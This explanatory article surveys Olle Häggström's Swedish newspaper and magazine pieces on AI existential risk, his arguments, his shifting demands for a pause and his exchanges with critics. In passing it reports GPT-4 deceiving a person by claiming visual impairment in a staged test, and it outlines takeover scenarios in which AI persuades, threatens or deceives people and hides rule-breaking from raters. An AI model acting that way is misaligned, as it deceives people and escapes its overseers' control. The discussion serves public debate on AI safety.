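# Olle Häggström's opinion articles on AI risk in the Swedish press

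## Who is Olle Häggström, and what has he published on AI risk in the Swedish press?

Olle Häggström (born 1967) is a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Since at least 2014 he has written for Swedish magazines and newspapers about machines becoming more intelligent than people. Since 2023 he has argued there that such machines could end human control over the future or cause human extinction. Some of his articles drew printed replies, including one from fellow academics and one from a former member of parliament.

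In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Häggström (2012) lists a degree in electrical engineering from 1991, a doctorate in mathematical statistics from 1994, a full professorship from 2000 and more than 80 peer-reviewed publications, mainly in probability theory. Many of them concern percolation, the study of how random links form large connected clusters. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2004. Chalmers now describes him as a probability theorist who has shifted much of his attention to futurology, existential risk and AI safety. Judging by the titles in his *List of publications*, the shift was gradual. In 2012 he and three co-authors had a paper on neural networks at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. By 2019 he was publishing on what goals an advanced AI might acquire, in a paper that challenged a leading theory on the subject.

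He also writes books for general readers. *Here Be Dragons* (2016) treats AI as one hazard among several, alongside geoengineering, nanotechnology and attempts to contact extraterrestrials. *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), published in spring 2021, is devoted to AI. In the afterword to its second edition, *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (Fri Tanke, 2023), he wrote that the two years since the first edition had brought a technological leap, with consequences that could be almost boundlessly good or could include human extinction. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, which launched his English-language Substack blog, Häggström calls the AI chapter of *Here Be Dragons* very much out of date. He had by then blogged in Swedish and English since 2011 at *Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström maintains").

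Before he wrote about AI, Häggström used the press to defend climate science and to oppose pseudoscience. *Forskare trakasseras av klimatskeptiker* ("Researchers harassed by climate sceptics"; Häggström, 2010) appeared in the Stockholm tabloid Aftonbladet on 9 April 2010. Chalmers' list of his work also includes a piece on how to tell science from pseudoscience and another asking why Södertörn University wanted a vice-chancellor hostile to science. In October 2017, after a panel at the European Parliament, he complained that the psychologist Steven Pinker had borrowed several arguments against AI risk from the standard repertoire of climate denial. The complaint appears in a half-year of his blog posts ending with *Do not obey in advance* (Häggström, 2017).

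### The vocabulary of the articles

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. A war or pandemic that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if humanity can recover from it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. In a Swedish talk on Chalmers' website, Häggström says that by creating superintelligence, humans would create a new species and become only the second most capable species on the planet. He adds that nobody should take for granted that this would end well for humans.

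AI alignment is the work of ensuring that advanced AI has goals compatible with human welfare. Häggström considers this work crucial because he expects AGI to be the best thing that ever happened to humanity if it has the right goals, and probably to ruin humanity if it doesn't.

### How Swedish opinion pages work

Swedish newspapers separate their editorials, which staff write, from signed opinion articles (*debattartiklar*), which outsiders such as politicians, researchers, company directors and campaigners submit. Editors choose which of these articles to print. Someone who disagrees with one can submit a reply (*replik*). The first author may then answer in a final rejoinder (*slutreplik*), which normally ends the exchange.

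Whoever opens an exchange therefore tends to get the last word. In early 2023, Häggström wrote the final rejoinder in a debate he had opened in the Gothenburg morning paper Göteborgs-Posten. A few weeks later, he replied to an article in Aftonbladet, and his opponent closed the debate.

While the Göteborgs-Posten exchange was running, OpenAI released a statement of its plans for AGI. Häggström thought the document highly relevant but had no room for it in his rejoinder, so he discussed it on his blog instead. He explains this in a run of March 2023 posts, the last of which is *OpenAI and the Manhattan project* (2023). His blog announces his printed articles and sometimes also contains parts of the argument that did not fit in them.

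Headlines also call for some caution, because editors often write them. In July 2026, the editors of the online culture magazine Opulens gave an essay by Häggström a title close to the one they had used in January. In his English translation, *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, he pointed out that the essay dealt with a subtler issue than its headline suggested.

DN Debatt is an opinion page in Dagens Nyheter, a large Stockholm morning paper. Swedes commonly regard it as the most prestigious place to publish a proposal or a warning, so it matters whether Häggström has written there about AI.

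### The articles on AI

The table gives the articles on AI for which there is evidence of both outlet and date. English titles in quotation marks are translations.

| Date | Outlet | Title | Kind of piece and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no. 7 | Forskning & Framsteg | *Vad händer när datorerna blir smartare än vi?* ("What happens when computers become smarter than we are?") | Magazine article on machines that overtake human intelligence |
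| 18 February 2023 | Göteborgs-Posten | Title not established | Opening opinion article, almost certainly his: leading AI companies are playing Russian roulette |
| Late February 2023, or 1 March at the latest | Göteborgs-Posten | Title not established | Final rejoinder in the same exchange, on OpenAI and the race towards AGI |
| 24 March 2023 | Ny Teknik | *Vi kan inte ta för givet att vi överlever en otillräckligt säkrad GPT-5* ("We cannot take for granted that we will survive an insufficiently secured GPT-5") | Opinion article on the risks of OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors |
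| By 16 April 2023 | Aftonbladet | "A break is needed to avoid AI apocalypse" | Reply in defence of a pause in training the largest models |
| 19 January 2026 | Opulens | *AI-utvecklingen måste stävjas snarast möjligt* ("The development of AI must be reined in without delay") | Essay calling for forceful intervention against the race to superintelligence |
| 7 July 2026 | Opulens | "AI: its runaway development must be stopped" | Essay on two rival views of what makes AI dangerous |

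The evidence for these entries is uneven. The oldest, *Vad händer när datorerna blir smartare än vi?* (Häggström, 2014), is listed in a university catalogue with its title, magazine and issue number. It appeared in the popular science magazine Forskning & Framsteg in the same year as *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how a machine far cleverer than people might escape control. Häggström reviewed the book that year and thought it might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides.

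A related article, *Ekonomiska följder av en intelligensexplosion* ("Economic consequences of an intelligence explosion"), may be slightly older. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves itself. The Chalmers list gives neither outlet nor year for the article, so it is not in the table. The neighbouring entries date from 2013, which suggests that Häggström was writing in Swedish about self-improving machines some ten years before ChatGPT.

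Häggström very probably wrote the opinion article that opened a debate about AI risk in Göteborgs-Posten on 18 February 2023. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) cite the article in *Setting the AI Agenda*, a study of Swedish opinion articles on AI, but do not name its author. It accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and described ChatGPT as only a small step from AGI. Six days later the newspaper printed *Skrämsel om AI döljer de verkliga problemen* ("Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems"), co-written by Moa Johansson, an AI researcher at Chalmers who also co-wrote the study. According to *AI*, a 2023 article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine GU Journal, Johansson and others accused Häggström of scaremongering in a Göteborgs-Posten opinion article. Häggström also wrote the final reply in the debate, which normally goes to whoever started it.

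Ny Teknik, a technology paper read by engineers, is the best documented of the 2023 outlets. On the day it published his article, Häggström posted the headline and first several paragraphs on his blog, stopping mid-sentence and referring readers to the paper for the rest.

Häggström's Aftonbladet reply was part of the dispute over the pause letter, a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI models. Häggström signed the letter. Mathias Sundin, an entrepreneur and former member of parliament for the Liberals, attacked it in Aftonbladet, and Häggström answered. The English title in the table comes from a press review by FUF, a Swedish development association, which lists the reply beside Sundin's two articles. The table gives the latest possible date for the reply, based on a 16 April blog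 post in which Häggström looked back on the exchange. That post is one of the April posts that led up to his *Are large language models intelligent?* (2023).

Two independent sources document the January 2026 essay. Opulens lists it under 19 January as a comment on an earlier contribution by Nette Wermeld Enström, and on 10 February ran a reply by the author Patrik Stigsson. Häggström (2026) translated the essay into English as *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* on the day it appeared, and told his subscribers that he had written it for a broader audience that knew less about AI than they did. The date of the July essay also comes from his blog, where he posted the translation as *Crunch Time for Humanity* on 7 July and said that the Swedish original was out that day.

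### Dagens Nyheter, Svenska Dagbladet and the interviews

The table includes nothing from Dagens Nyheter or Svenska Dagbladet, Stockholm's two large morning papers, because no opinion article on AI by Häggström in either paper has a confirmed title and date. This is weak evidence that none exists. He announced no such article in his blog posts from 9 July to 23 December 2017 or in his Substack headlines from April to early July 2026, but these cover only two short periods in a long career.

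Dagens Nyheter interviewed Häggström and the researcher Anders Sandberg about threats to human survival for a large feature published on 3 September 2017. The occasion was a two-month programme for visiting researchers on existential risk, which Häggström had organised at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg. Häggström noted at the time that Swedish public radio also covered the programme, with a 20-minute feature on the national channel P1 and conversations on two local stations. In July he had discussed AI on P1 after remarks by Elon Musk. Journalists were therefore already seeking him out on the subject in 2017, though no opinion article by him on AI is on record from that time.

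Readers can easily mistake this kind of coverage for his own writing, especially coverage from 2023. In the week after the Ny Teknik article, more journalists contacted Häggström than ever before. He attributed the first calls to the article and the larger number that followed to the pause letter. The headlines he then collected on his blog are from interviews. The GU Journal piece is also an interview, in which a reporter chose what to quote and contrasted his views with Johansson's. His chapter on the ultimate risks of AI in Boman, Häggström and colleagues' *Livet med AI* ("Life with AI") is his own text, but it appeared in a report, not in the press.

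### Outlets and timing

Of the seven pieces in the table, one is from 2014, four were published within about two months in early 2023, and two are from 2026. The first of the 2023 articles appeared less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Häggström had been interested in the subject for much longer, but in the same weeks he was changing his mind about whether anyone could or should try to halt AI development, so he had something new to ask for. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish opinion articles on AI in general also became much more frequent from January 2023, though the increase was steeper for near-term risks than for the long-term risks that Häggström writes about.

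The same study offers a partial check on whether the list is complete for those years. It found four articles on long-term risk by one unnamed mathematician, who is probably Häggström. The table also has four newspaper pieces by him from the study's period, but the match may be a coincidence. The study drew on "leading Swedish newspapers", which may not include a technology paper such as Ny Teknik. If they don't, the table is missing at least one of the four articles, which could be from any year before the end of October 2023. The researchers offer their full list of titles and authors on request, which would show whether any are missing.

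Most of the dates after 2014 come from Häggström's own announcements or from a study whose coverage ends in October 2023, so he may have published articles between the Aftonbladet reply and the first Opulens essay that these sources don't record. The evidence for the range of outlets is somewhat stronger. In 2023 he published in a regional morning paper, an engineers' paper and a national tabloid within two months. Both pieces from 2026 are essays in a culture magazine, where writers have more room than on a debate page but usually fewer readers.

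## What do the articles argue, and what do they ask for?

Häggström has made much the same case since March 2023. He argues that companies are building machines that may soon outthink people, that nobody knows how to ensure they have safe goals, and that someone should therefore stop the race to build them. The call to stop the race is the newest part, since two years before the Ny Teknik article he was still telling readers that halting AI was hopeless.

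### The argument in Ny Teknik

The article of 24 March 2023 came out within two weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4. In the opening paragraphs, which Häggström (2023) reproduced on his blog, he asks what allowed humans to rise from almost nothing to dominance of the planet in 100,000 years. He answers that it was intelligence, and that muscle and stamina had very little to do with it. This broad claim is hard to dispute, but the 100,000 years complicate it. Human brains have changed much less in that time than human societies have, so much of the rise must come from knowledge that people accumulated and shared. This is little reassurance about AI, because language models train on the same knowledge.

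He next argues that people are now automating intelligence and handing it over to machines. In a seminar abstract, the Institute for Futures Studies' *Large language models, AI risk and AI alignment*, he calls intelligence "the one key asset that has brought our tremendous success so far". The claim about automation is also empirical, and in 2023 his Swedish opponents disputed it more than any other step in his argument. His main evidence was GPT-4, which he thought was too flawed to count as AGI but so broadly competent that calling it narrow would be an insult.

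Häggström thinks AI could help solve the great environmental and social problems, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hardly exaggerated in 2018 when he ranked AI above electricity and fire in importance. He also grants that discrimination, disinformation and spam need attention, but he puts the risk from AGI above all three.

Häggström cites Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines would eventually surpass human thought and that people could then no longer count on controlling them. Häggström's (2023) webinar slides, *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, quote Turing in English as saying that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing was guessing about machines nobody had built, and citing him shows that the worry is old and has a distinguished origin but doesn't show that it is correct.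 The argument depends mainly on the conceptual inference that if humans control the planet because they are the most intelligent beings on it, then more intelligent beings could take that control away.

Whether the machines would do so depends on their goals, so the next step in the argument, also conceptual, is that humanity's fate would depend on those goals too. Alignment research, which tries to get the goals right, got going only half a century after Turing's warning and has not solved the problem.

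The blog extract's last step is that an AI catastrophe doesn't require robots, though viewers of the Terminator films may think it does. Häggström credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American pioneer of alignment research, with seeing this in the 2000s. The extract ends before Häggström names a likelier route, but he describes one in the afterword to *Tänkande maskiner* that Fri Tanke published later that year. He argues there that an AI that is good with language can get people to act for it, perhaps by persuading, threatening or deceiving them. A population that had grown passive might even hand over power voluntarily.

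The cases Häggström cites are, by his own account, mostly isolated and harmless. In 2022 Google's language model LaMDA convinced one of the company's engineers that it was conscious, and the engineer put it in touch with a lawyer. In a staged test before its release, GPT-4 offered a person money to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out of a website. When the person jokingly asked whether they were talking to a robot, the model claimed to be visually impaired. These cases show that a system without a body can get things done in the physical world through people, which refutes the objection about robots, but they don't show that any system could take over a country.

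Häggström thinks that to take power, AI would need to be better than people only at a broad enough range of the relevant skills, not at everything. In a talk in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"; Häggström, 2025), he doubted that an AI would have to learn to tie a shoelace before it was ready to take over the world.

### Where the weight falls

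The argument leans most heavily on two claims: that alignment is unsolved, and that failing to solve it would probably be fatal.

In the afterword, Häggström goes through the main methods of the day for making AI systems behave as intended. The most widely used was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Häggström accepts that this can make a chatbot behave decently 99 times in 100. He argues that this may be tolerable in a chatbot, but not in a system that could destroy humanity on the hundredth occasion. The method also depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad. If a future model delivers a program of 100,000 lines, no human rater will spot a Trojan horse hidden in it. Training a model not to break the rules then becomes indistinguishable from training it to break them only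 where nobody notices.

This claim describes the state of a research field, so it could go out of date. Häggström repeated it in January 2026, writing that there was no convincing plan for solving the problem. In the afterword he rates the difficulty of alignment on a scale borrowed from Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem (an open question in computer science) to impossible. Häggström places alignment somewhere around the middle or further towards impossible, but admits that he can't be certain.

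The articles give less support for the claim that failure would be fatal. In the English version of his January 2026 essay, Häggström argues that almost any goal is compatible with arbitrarily high intelligence. If he is right, a very intelligent machine could have bad goals, but this doesn't show that bad goals are likely. For that he needs the further argument that an AI, whatever its ultimate goal, will usually have a better chance of achieving it if it escapes its owners' control. He sets out this argument in his book but leaves it mostly implicit in the articles.

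In the same essay he points to how humans treat other species, by destroying ecosystems and by factory farming. Habitat destruction drives species extinct, often without any ill will, which fits Yudkowsky's remark, which Häggström quotes, that an AI could have other uses for the atoms in our bodies. Pigs and chickens, however, exist in enormous numbers, so their situation is a reason to fear subjugation more than extinction.

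### The two Opulens essays

By January 2026, Häggström was describing a race already under way, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The forecasters Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI, had concluded that AI systems might take over AI development within a few years. A company could then put hundreds of thousands or even millions of digital researchers to work and might reach superintelligence within months. This forecast gives his argument a timeframe, which the opening of the Ny Teknik article lacked. It also explains why he treats competition itself as a danger, since a company that stops to solve alignment risks losing its lead.

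Häggström could also cite more eminent allies. Geoffrey Hinton had warned at the 2024 Nobel banquet that the technology behind his prize could end in catastrophe, and Yoshua Bengio had said that he should have seen the danger earlier. Their support makes it hard to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders hold, but it doesn't settle the matter, because equally eminent experts disagree. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun, whom the afterword describes as a notorious denier of AI risk.

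Much of the January essay is about why so few people act. Häggström thinks some are resigned, but more often they deny the risk, either because they believe machines can't become that intelligent or because they expect intelligent machines to be moral. He finds it unacceptable that a few thousand developers in northern California put eight billion lives at risk, and ends by calling for strong interventions from legislators and others.

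In July 2026 he turned to a quarrel among the critics of AI. One camp, as Häggström describes it in his translation, thinks AI is dangerous because it is too stupid: it invents facts, treats loan applicants unfairly and degrades human language. The other camp, his own, fears that AI is becoming too smart. Häggström (2024) had described a similar split in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's discovery that the two communities "despise each other". He once hoped for a united front, since both camps distrust the leading companies and want far-reaching regulation. By the time of the July article he doubted that this was realistic, and he accused the first camp of inadvertently helping the billionaires who drive the race.

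Häggström's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to a few trusted firms because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. That danger comes from competence, which critics who call every model a glorified autocomplete have trouble explaining. But the division is less clear than he suggests, because his own argument about the hundredth occasion concerns a system that is both very capable and unreliable, which could worry people in either camp.

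The July essay also contains his clearest argument about timing. Häggström argues that nobody can identify the last safe moment to stop, so humanity will stop either too early or too late, and too early is better. This is his reply to anyone who would wait until that moment to get the benefits of AI. The argument is persuasive if one accepts that stopping too late could mean extinction. He does not estimate the harm from stopping too early, such as delayed medical treatments, and a reader who thinks the catastrophe very unlikely will want that estimate.

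### From "drop that idea" to the emergency brake

Häggström refers readers of the January essay to *Tänkande maskiner* for his answers to the two kinds of denial. The 2021 edition advised anyone who wanted to halt AI development to "drop that idea". He wasn't sure even then that the benefits outweighed the risks, but he thought the incentives to continue were so strong that campaigners for a halt would end up "in opposition to an entire world", and that they would do better to influence the direction of development.

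He did not regard every moratorium as hopeless. In *Framtida AI utan AGI* ("Future AI without AGI"), a chapter of the same edition, he writes sympathetically about an open letter calling for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and thinks its warning about an arms race, if anything, understates the danger. He apparently considered a particular military application a more reasonable target for a moratorium than AI development as a whole.

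His view shifted gradually during 2022. On 16 December, a little over two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he raised the idea of an emergency brake in a YouTube lecture, though he was nervous about looking like a Luddite. A week later AI Impacts (2022) published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by the researcher Katja Grace that argues against some 18 reasons for dismissing the idea. He writes in the afterword that his nervousness then went away. Early in 2023 he also came into contact with Kokotajlo, who was then still at OpenAI. On the blog he started later, Häggström says that this was when he finally saw the need to take seriously the possibility that the decisive transition was years away, not decades as he had once assumed.

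In a post on 1 March 2023, Häggström translated the passage from his book into English, called it misguided and revealed that he was its author. He had changed his mind because the risks had become alarming and the technical solutions looked precarious. He therefore thought that using regulation to buy time could no longer be ruled out, though he still considered it precarious, above all because of international competition.

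Six months later, in the afterword, he argued more sharply that slowing AI down against the will of markets and states looked enormously difficult, as did solving alignment in time. But humanity had to manage at least one of them, so it made little sense to declare one impossible in advance. This is a good argument against the dismissiveness of his 2021 edition, though it doesn't show that a halt is feasible or that it would be easier than alignment.

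On feasibility, the afterword adds that the political situation had changed. The pause letter had brought the idea of an emergency brake into public debate in a way Häggström could not have imagined in 2021. Congress was holding hearings, and Britain had set up a task force on the most advanced models. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted in full a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These were signs of political attention, but they did not slow AI development.

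He also changed his mind about Yudkowsky. Through 2022 and into 2023, he had agreed with those who found Yudkowsky's pessimism demoralising for people working on alignment. Häggström (2024) credits the change to a graphic Olah published in June 2023, which shows a scale of how difficult alignment could be. He reasons that if nobody knows how hard the problem is, researchers need to hear the case that it may be close to impossible, and that false cheerfulness could encourage companies to rush ahead.

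In the January 2026 essay, Häggström describes a podcast he did with Adam Cwejman, political editor of Göteborgs-Posten. After going through the political and market obstacles to changing course, Cwejman concluded that "the die is cast; now we must wait for the outcome." Häggström answered that it was premature to call the obstacles insurmountable when nobody had tried to overcome them. Cwejman's position was close to the one Häggström had expressed in print in 2021.

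### What he asks for

Häggström's demands vary with the occasion. The table includes the pause letter, which he signed but did not write, and statements from outside the press where they are more explicit than the articles.

| Date | Where | Demand | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | Blog post | Regulation to buy time for technical solutions | No measure or duration |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months, with GPT-4 as the threshold |
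| 24 March 2023 | Ny Teknik | No explicit demand in the part on his blog; the headline implies that GPT-5 must be made safe | None |
| Late March 2023 | Interview with GU Journal | International agreement banning the building of superhuman AI indefinitely | Rules as strict as those on nuclear proliferation |
| April 2023 | Aftonbladet | Agreements to slow the pace | No parties or terms in the press review by FUF |
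| May 2025 | Talk in Lund | Emergency brake on the most powerful systems | Limited in scope, but with no threshold |
| 19 January 2026 | Opulens | Strong interventions by legislators and others to curb the race | No measure |
| 7 July 2026 | Opulens | Government intervention and, in the end, international agreements to stop the race | "As soon as possible" |

The most precise demand, a six-month pause, is the one Häggström believed in least. In the afterword he says that most signatories of the pause letter, himself included, knew that six months was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the real purpose was to draw attention to the risks. His most radical demand, the indefinite ban, came in an interview in which he agreed with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also wanted military force to deter states from breaking such a ban. Häggström reports this proposal in the afterword without saying whether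 he supports it.

The printed articles are vaguer, partly for lack of space. Häggström says he used most of his Aftonbladet reply to explain why AI might threaten human survival. The two Opulens essays are longer, but neither names a limit on computing power, an inspection body or a penalty for cheating. In July he explains that a halt will require political pressure and that he writes partly to create it. That is a reasonable aim for a magazine essay, but the essays give legislators who agree with him no proposal to vote on.

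By then, people in the AI industry were also asking for a slower pace. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced development, and OpenAI expressed similar concerns three days later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that some 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western labs, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Häggström wants more than this. He points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposed to stop as soon as possible, and that both intended to keep going in the meantime, although headlines around the world claimed they had proposed to stop.

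### The 2023 forecasts in late 2026

The headline in Ny Teknik was that we could not take for granted that we would survive an insufficiently secured GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (the date is from the programmer Simon Willison). Strictly speaking, humanity's survival doesn't refute the headline, which was about what people were entitled to assume beforehand. Häggström had himself drawn a parallel with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists thought it extremely unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their report asked for further study, and the test went ahead. Although the atmosphere did not ignite, he still counts the decision among the most hair-raising gambles in history.

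The defence is sound, but it makes the claim hard to test. If GPT-5 carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, survival was the expected result 99 times in 100, so it is very weak evidence against that estimate. It would be strong evidence against an estimate of 90%, but Häggström did not give one. In the afterword he wrote only that GPT-5 might turn out to be as harmless as its predecessor, or might cross a threshold beyond which models could systematically manipulate people. No takeover followed, so readers who took the headline as a warning about that particular model were alarmed too early.

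The day before GPT-5's release, Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asked readers to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He compared the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. By then, his complaint was that nobody had asked the public to consent to the risk, whereas the taxi passengers could refuse.

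His forecasts of when AGI would arrive were imprecise. In spring 2023 he told GU Journal that it might be 20 to 30 years away, but that it would most likely come "within a decade or even next year". It did not come in 2024, and the decade runs until 2033. The afterword is more careful, saying that the decisive breakthrough could well come in the 2020s, but that the 2030s, the 2040s or later remained quite reasonable. In July 2026 he still wrote about machines vastly superior to humans as something in the future.

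The shorter estimates now look less doubtful than they did for a while. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* described the GPT-5 project as troubled and reported no sign of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023, but that assessment is now out of date. In his Lund talk, Häggström cited a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the length of software tasks AI could manage, measured in expert human working time, had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months on average. By July 2026, as Häggström reports, a growing number of insiders and independent experts believed that AI would soon drive its own improvement, and Anthropic had argued in June that this could happen within a few years.

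His 2023 forecasts have held up best on programming. Models could write only short pieces of code at the time, but he predicted in the afterword that they would get much better at it. He also suspected that AI might already be starting to speed up AI research. By July 2026, AI was writing a substantial share of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI.

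## What did critics reply, and how did he answer?

Critics in the Swedish press raised four objections to warnings like Häggström's: talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, a pause would let China take the lead, the takeover scenario is a fantasy, and fear of superintelligence benefits the companies building it. Häggström has answered the fantasy objection at length and mostly well, and he has some evidence against the distraction objection. He has said little about the China objection, and he dismissed the one about the companies in a footnote. Much of his reply appeared outside the newspapers, in a book chapter, on his blog and in a 2024 essay, so people who followed only the printed exchanges saw only part of it.

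### Göteborgs-Posten and the harms of today

Moa Johansson and her co-authors, whose names are not established, replied to the Russian roulette article of February 2023 by charging that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems.

Johansson gave her reasons to GU Journal that spring. She thought ChatGPT was impressive but "nowhere near general intelligence". She said it worked well because its makers had combined enormous amounts of text with human feedback, and that people read too much into the result, as they do with robotic vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. She saw no scientific evidence that language models want to take the place of humans, and no guarantee that making a neural network bigger would make it superintelligent. But she said the models had given swindlers, spammers and political influence campaigns an excellent tool, and that running them took a great deal of energy.

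Johansson's priorities depend on her view of the technology, since hardly anyone would put spam ahead of extinction unless they thought extinction very unlikely. Häggström made much the same point against the journal Nature, which in summer 2023 ran an unsigned editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. In the afterword that Fri Tanke published, he agrees that people should stop talking about existential risk if there is none, but objects that the editorial simply assumed this. That objection is fair to Nature, but Johansson did give reasons for her view.

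In his 2024 essay on AI ethics and AI safety, Häggström also asks whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. If public concern about AI is fixed, every article on extinction leaves less concern for discrimination and fraud. But alarm about extinction might also make people care more about AI in general, including some of the nearer problems. He cites two preliminary studies. E. Grunewald examined several indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics after the surge of extinction headlines in spring 2023, and found a substantial net increase during the rest of the year. D. Friedrich found in an experiment that reading about AI safety concerns made people more willing to support action on AI ethics problems. Häggström admits that neither study settles the question, since a great deal else happened in 2023.

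Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish opinion articles on near-term risk increased more steeply than those on existential risk. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Häggström and his allies were crowding others out of the opinion pages. It doesn't show that the alarm helped, because ChatGPT could have driven up articles on both kinds of risk. Nor does it show whether legislators had less time for present harms.

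In the same essay, Häggström observed that the demands for silence came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side, and that people in AI safety almost never complained about the actual work of AI ethicists. This asymmetry had shrunk by July 2026, when he criticized the critics who think AI is too stupid.

Häggström never refuted Johansson's point about scaling, and he didn't really need to, because his argument requires only a serious chance that scaling works. He granted in GU Journal that there might be limitations nobody knew of. They disagreed about how likely scaling was to work, and about who should have to prove what before the companies go on. Johansson's description of ChatGPT was reasonable in 2023, but it looks too confident as a guide to the following few years, given how well models now write code.

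Johansson and Häggström agreed that legislation was necessary. Johansson also wanted companies to take responsibility for their products and for how they collect training data. Häggström expected the EU's AI Act to be out of date before it came into force, and thought it would have done nothing about OpenAI's models even if the United States had been in the EU.

Häggström's final reply ended a debate that had come to centre on OpenAI's part in the race towards AGI. He had no room there to discuss a statement by OpenAI, so he did so on his blog, using a comparison from the American blogger Scott Alexander. In it, ExxonMobil declares that preventing climate change is its core value and promises to do everything environmentalists ask "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist would be briefly pleased, then wonder why the company planned to keep pumping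 oil until then. The comparison supports the charge of recklessness, because OpenAI itself called the risks extraordinary. It is no argument against Johansson, since a company can be wrong about how powerful its products will become.

### Aftonbladet and the Chinese lead

Mathias Sundin, chairman of the Warp Institute foundation, opened the April exchange by attacking the pause letter. FUF's *Week 15* (2023) quotes him as writing that AI development "is not a threat and does not need to be paused". He argued that the democracies were ahead and that a pause would give "China, Russia and other malicious actors a chance to catch up", or even to take the lead. He also asked which breakthroughs might never happen if the technology suffered.

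Häggström replied that avoiding disaster would take agreements to slow the pace. He regretted that Sundin's rhetoric risked encouraging a dangerous race, and accused him of assuming that Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to act responsibly and cooperate.

Neither calling this assumption a prejudice nor Sundin's phrase "malicious actors" is evidence of whether China would cooperate. The strength of Sundin's objection depends on what is paused and by whom. If only Western companies stop, he is right that others can catch up. If China joins the agreement, he is predicting that it would cheat. The Chinese government would have a selfish reason to comply if it also feared losing control of AI, but somebody would first have to persuade it of that danger, and Häggström's articles don't name any inspectors who could detect cheating.

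He discussed China again in Fri Tanke's afterword that September. He wrote that the competition should be neither ignored nor exaggerated, because most signs suggested that the leading Chinese companies lacked the means to overtake their American rivals for at least the next few years. If so, the American companies could probably pause for six months and keep their lead. But this does little to support the indefinite ban he had told GU Journal he wanted, because a lead of a few years would eventually run out. In June 2026, Häggström addressed a Substack post on Europe's future to "those of us who have paid too little attention to AI geopolitics". He seems to include himself, and the Aftonbladet debate suggests that he had indeed paid it too little attention.

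The argument about China rested on a more basic disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all. If AI poses no threat, a pause would do only harm, and Sundin hardly needs the argument about China. But it matters much less which country builds superintelligence first if no owner could control it.

### "Not even a little" intelligent

In his final reply, Sundin called the risks "pure speculation" and "a fantasy", and said that GPT-4 couldn't think and wasn't intelligent, "not even a little".

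Häggström answered on his blog a week after his first account of the exchange, in an essay he later expanded for the afterword. He asks readers to imagine that they doubt he has any intelligence and test him with a puzzle. In the puzzle, Michael is in a famous French museum, looking at its best-known painting, and the painter reminds him of a cartoon character. Readers ask Häggström which country the thing in the character's hand comes from. The answer goes from the Louvre to the Mona Lisa, to Leonardo da Vinci, to the Ninja Turtle who shares his name, to the turtle's katana, and finally to Japan. Google's language model PaLM produced this answer in 2022, and anyone would count it as reasoning if Häggström had produced it.

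He then goes through the usual arguments that such a system cannot be intelligent, and asks of each whether it would also prove that people aren't:

- Language models make stupid mistakes. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas filled some 50 pages with blunders by GPT-4, which for instance got 1405 × 1421 wrong by 480. People blunder too. If the point is that models blunder more often, the difference is one of degree, and it depends on who picks the questions.
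- They are only mathematics. The parts are certainly simple and dumb, but brains consist of atoms, and no atom is intelligent.
- They only predict the next word. This confuses what a system was trained for with what it does. Evolution shaped humans to leave offspring, yet a driving instructor who recommends seat belts is not merely trying to procreate.
- They have no contact with the things they write about. Human contact with a chair is also indirect, by way of light, sound and nerve signals.
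- They lack consciousness. Nobody knows this, Häggström replies, and consciousness concerns what it feels like to be someone, while intelligence concerns what someone can do.

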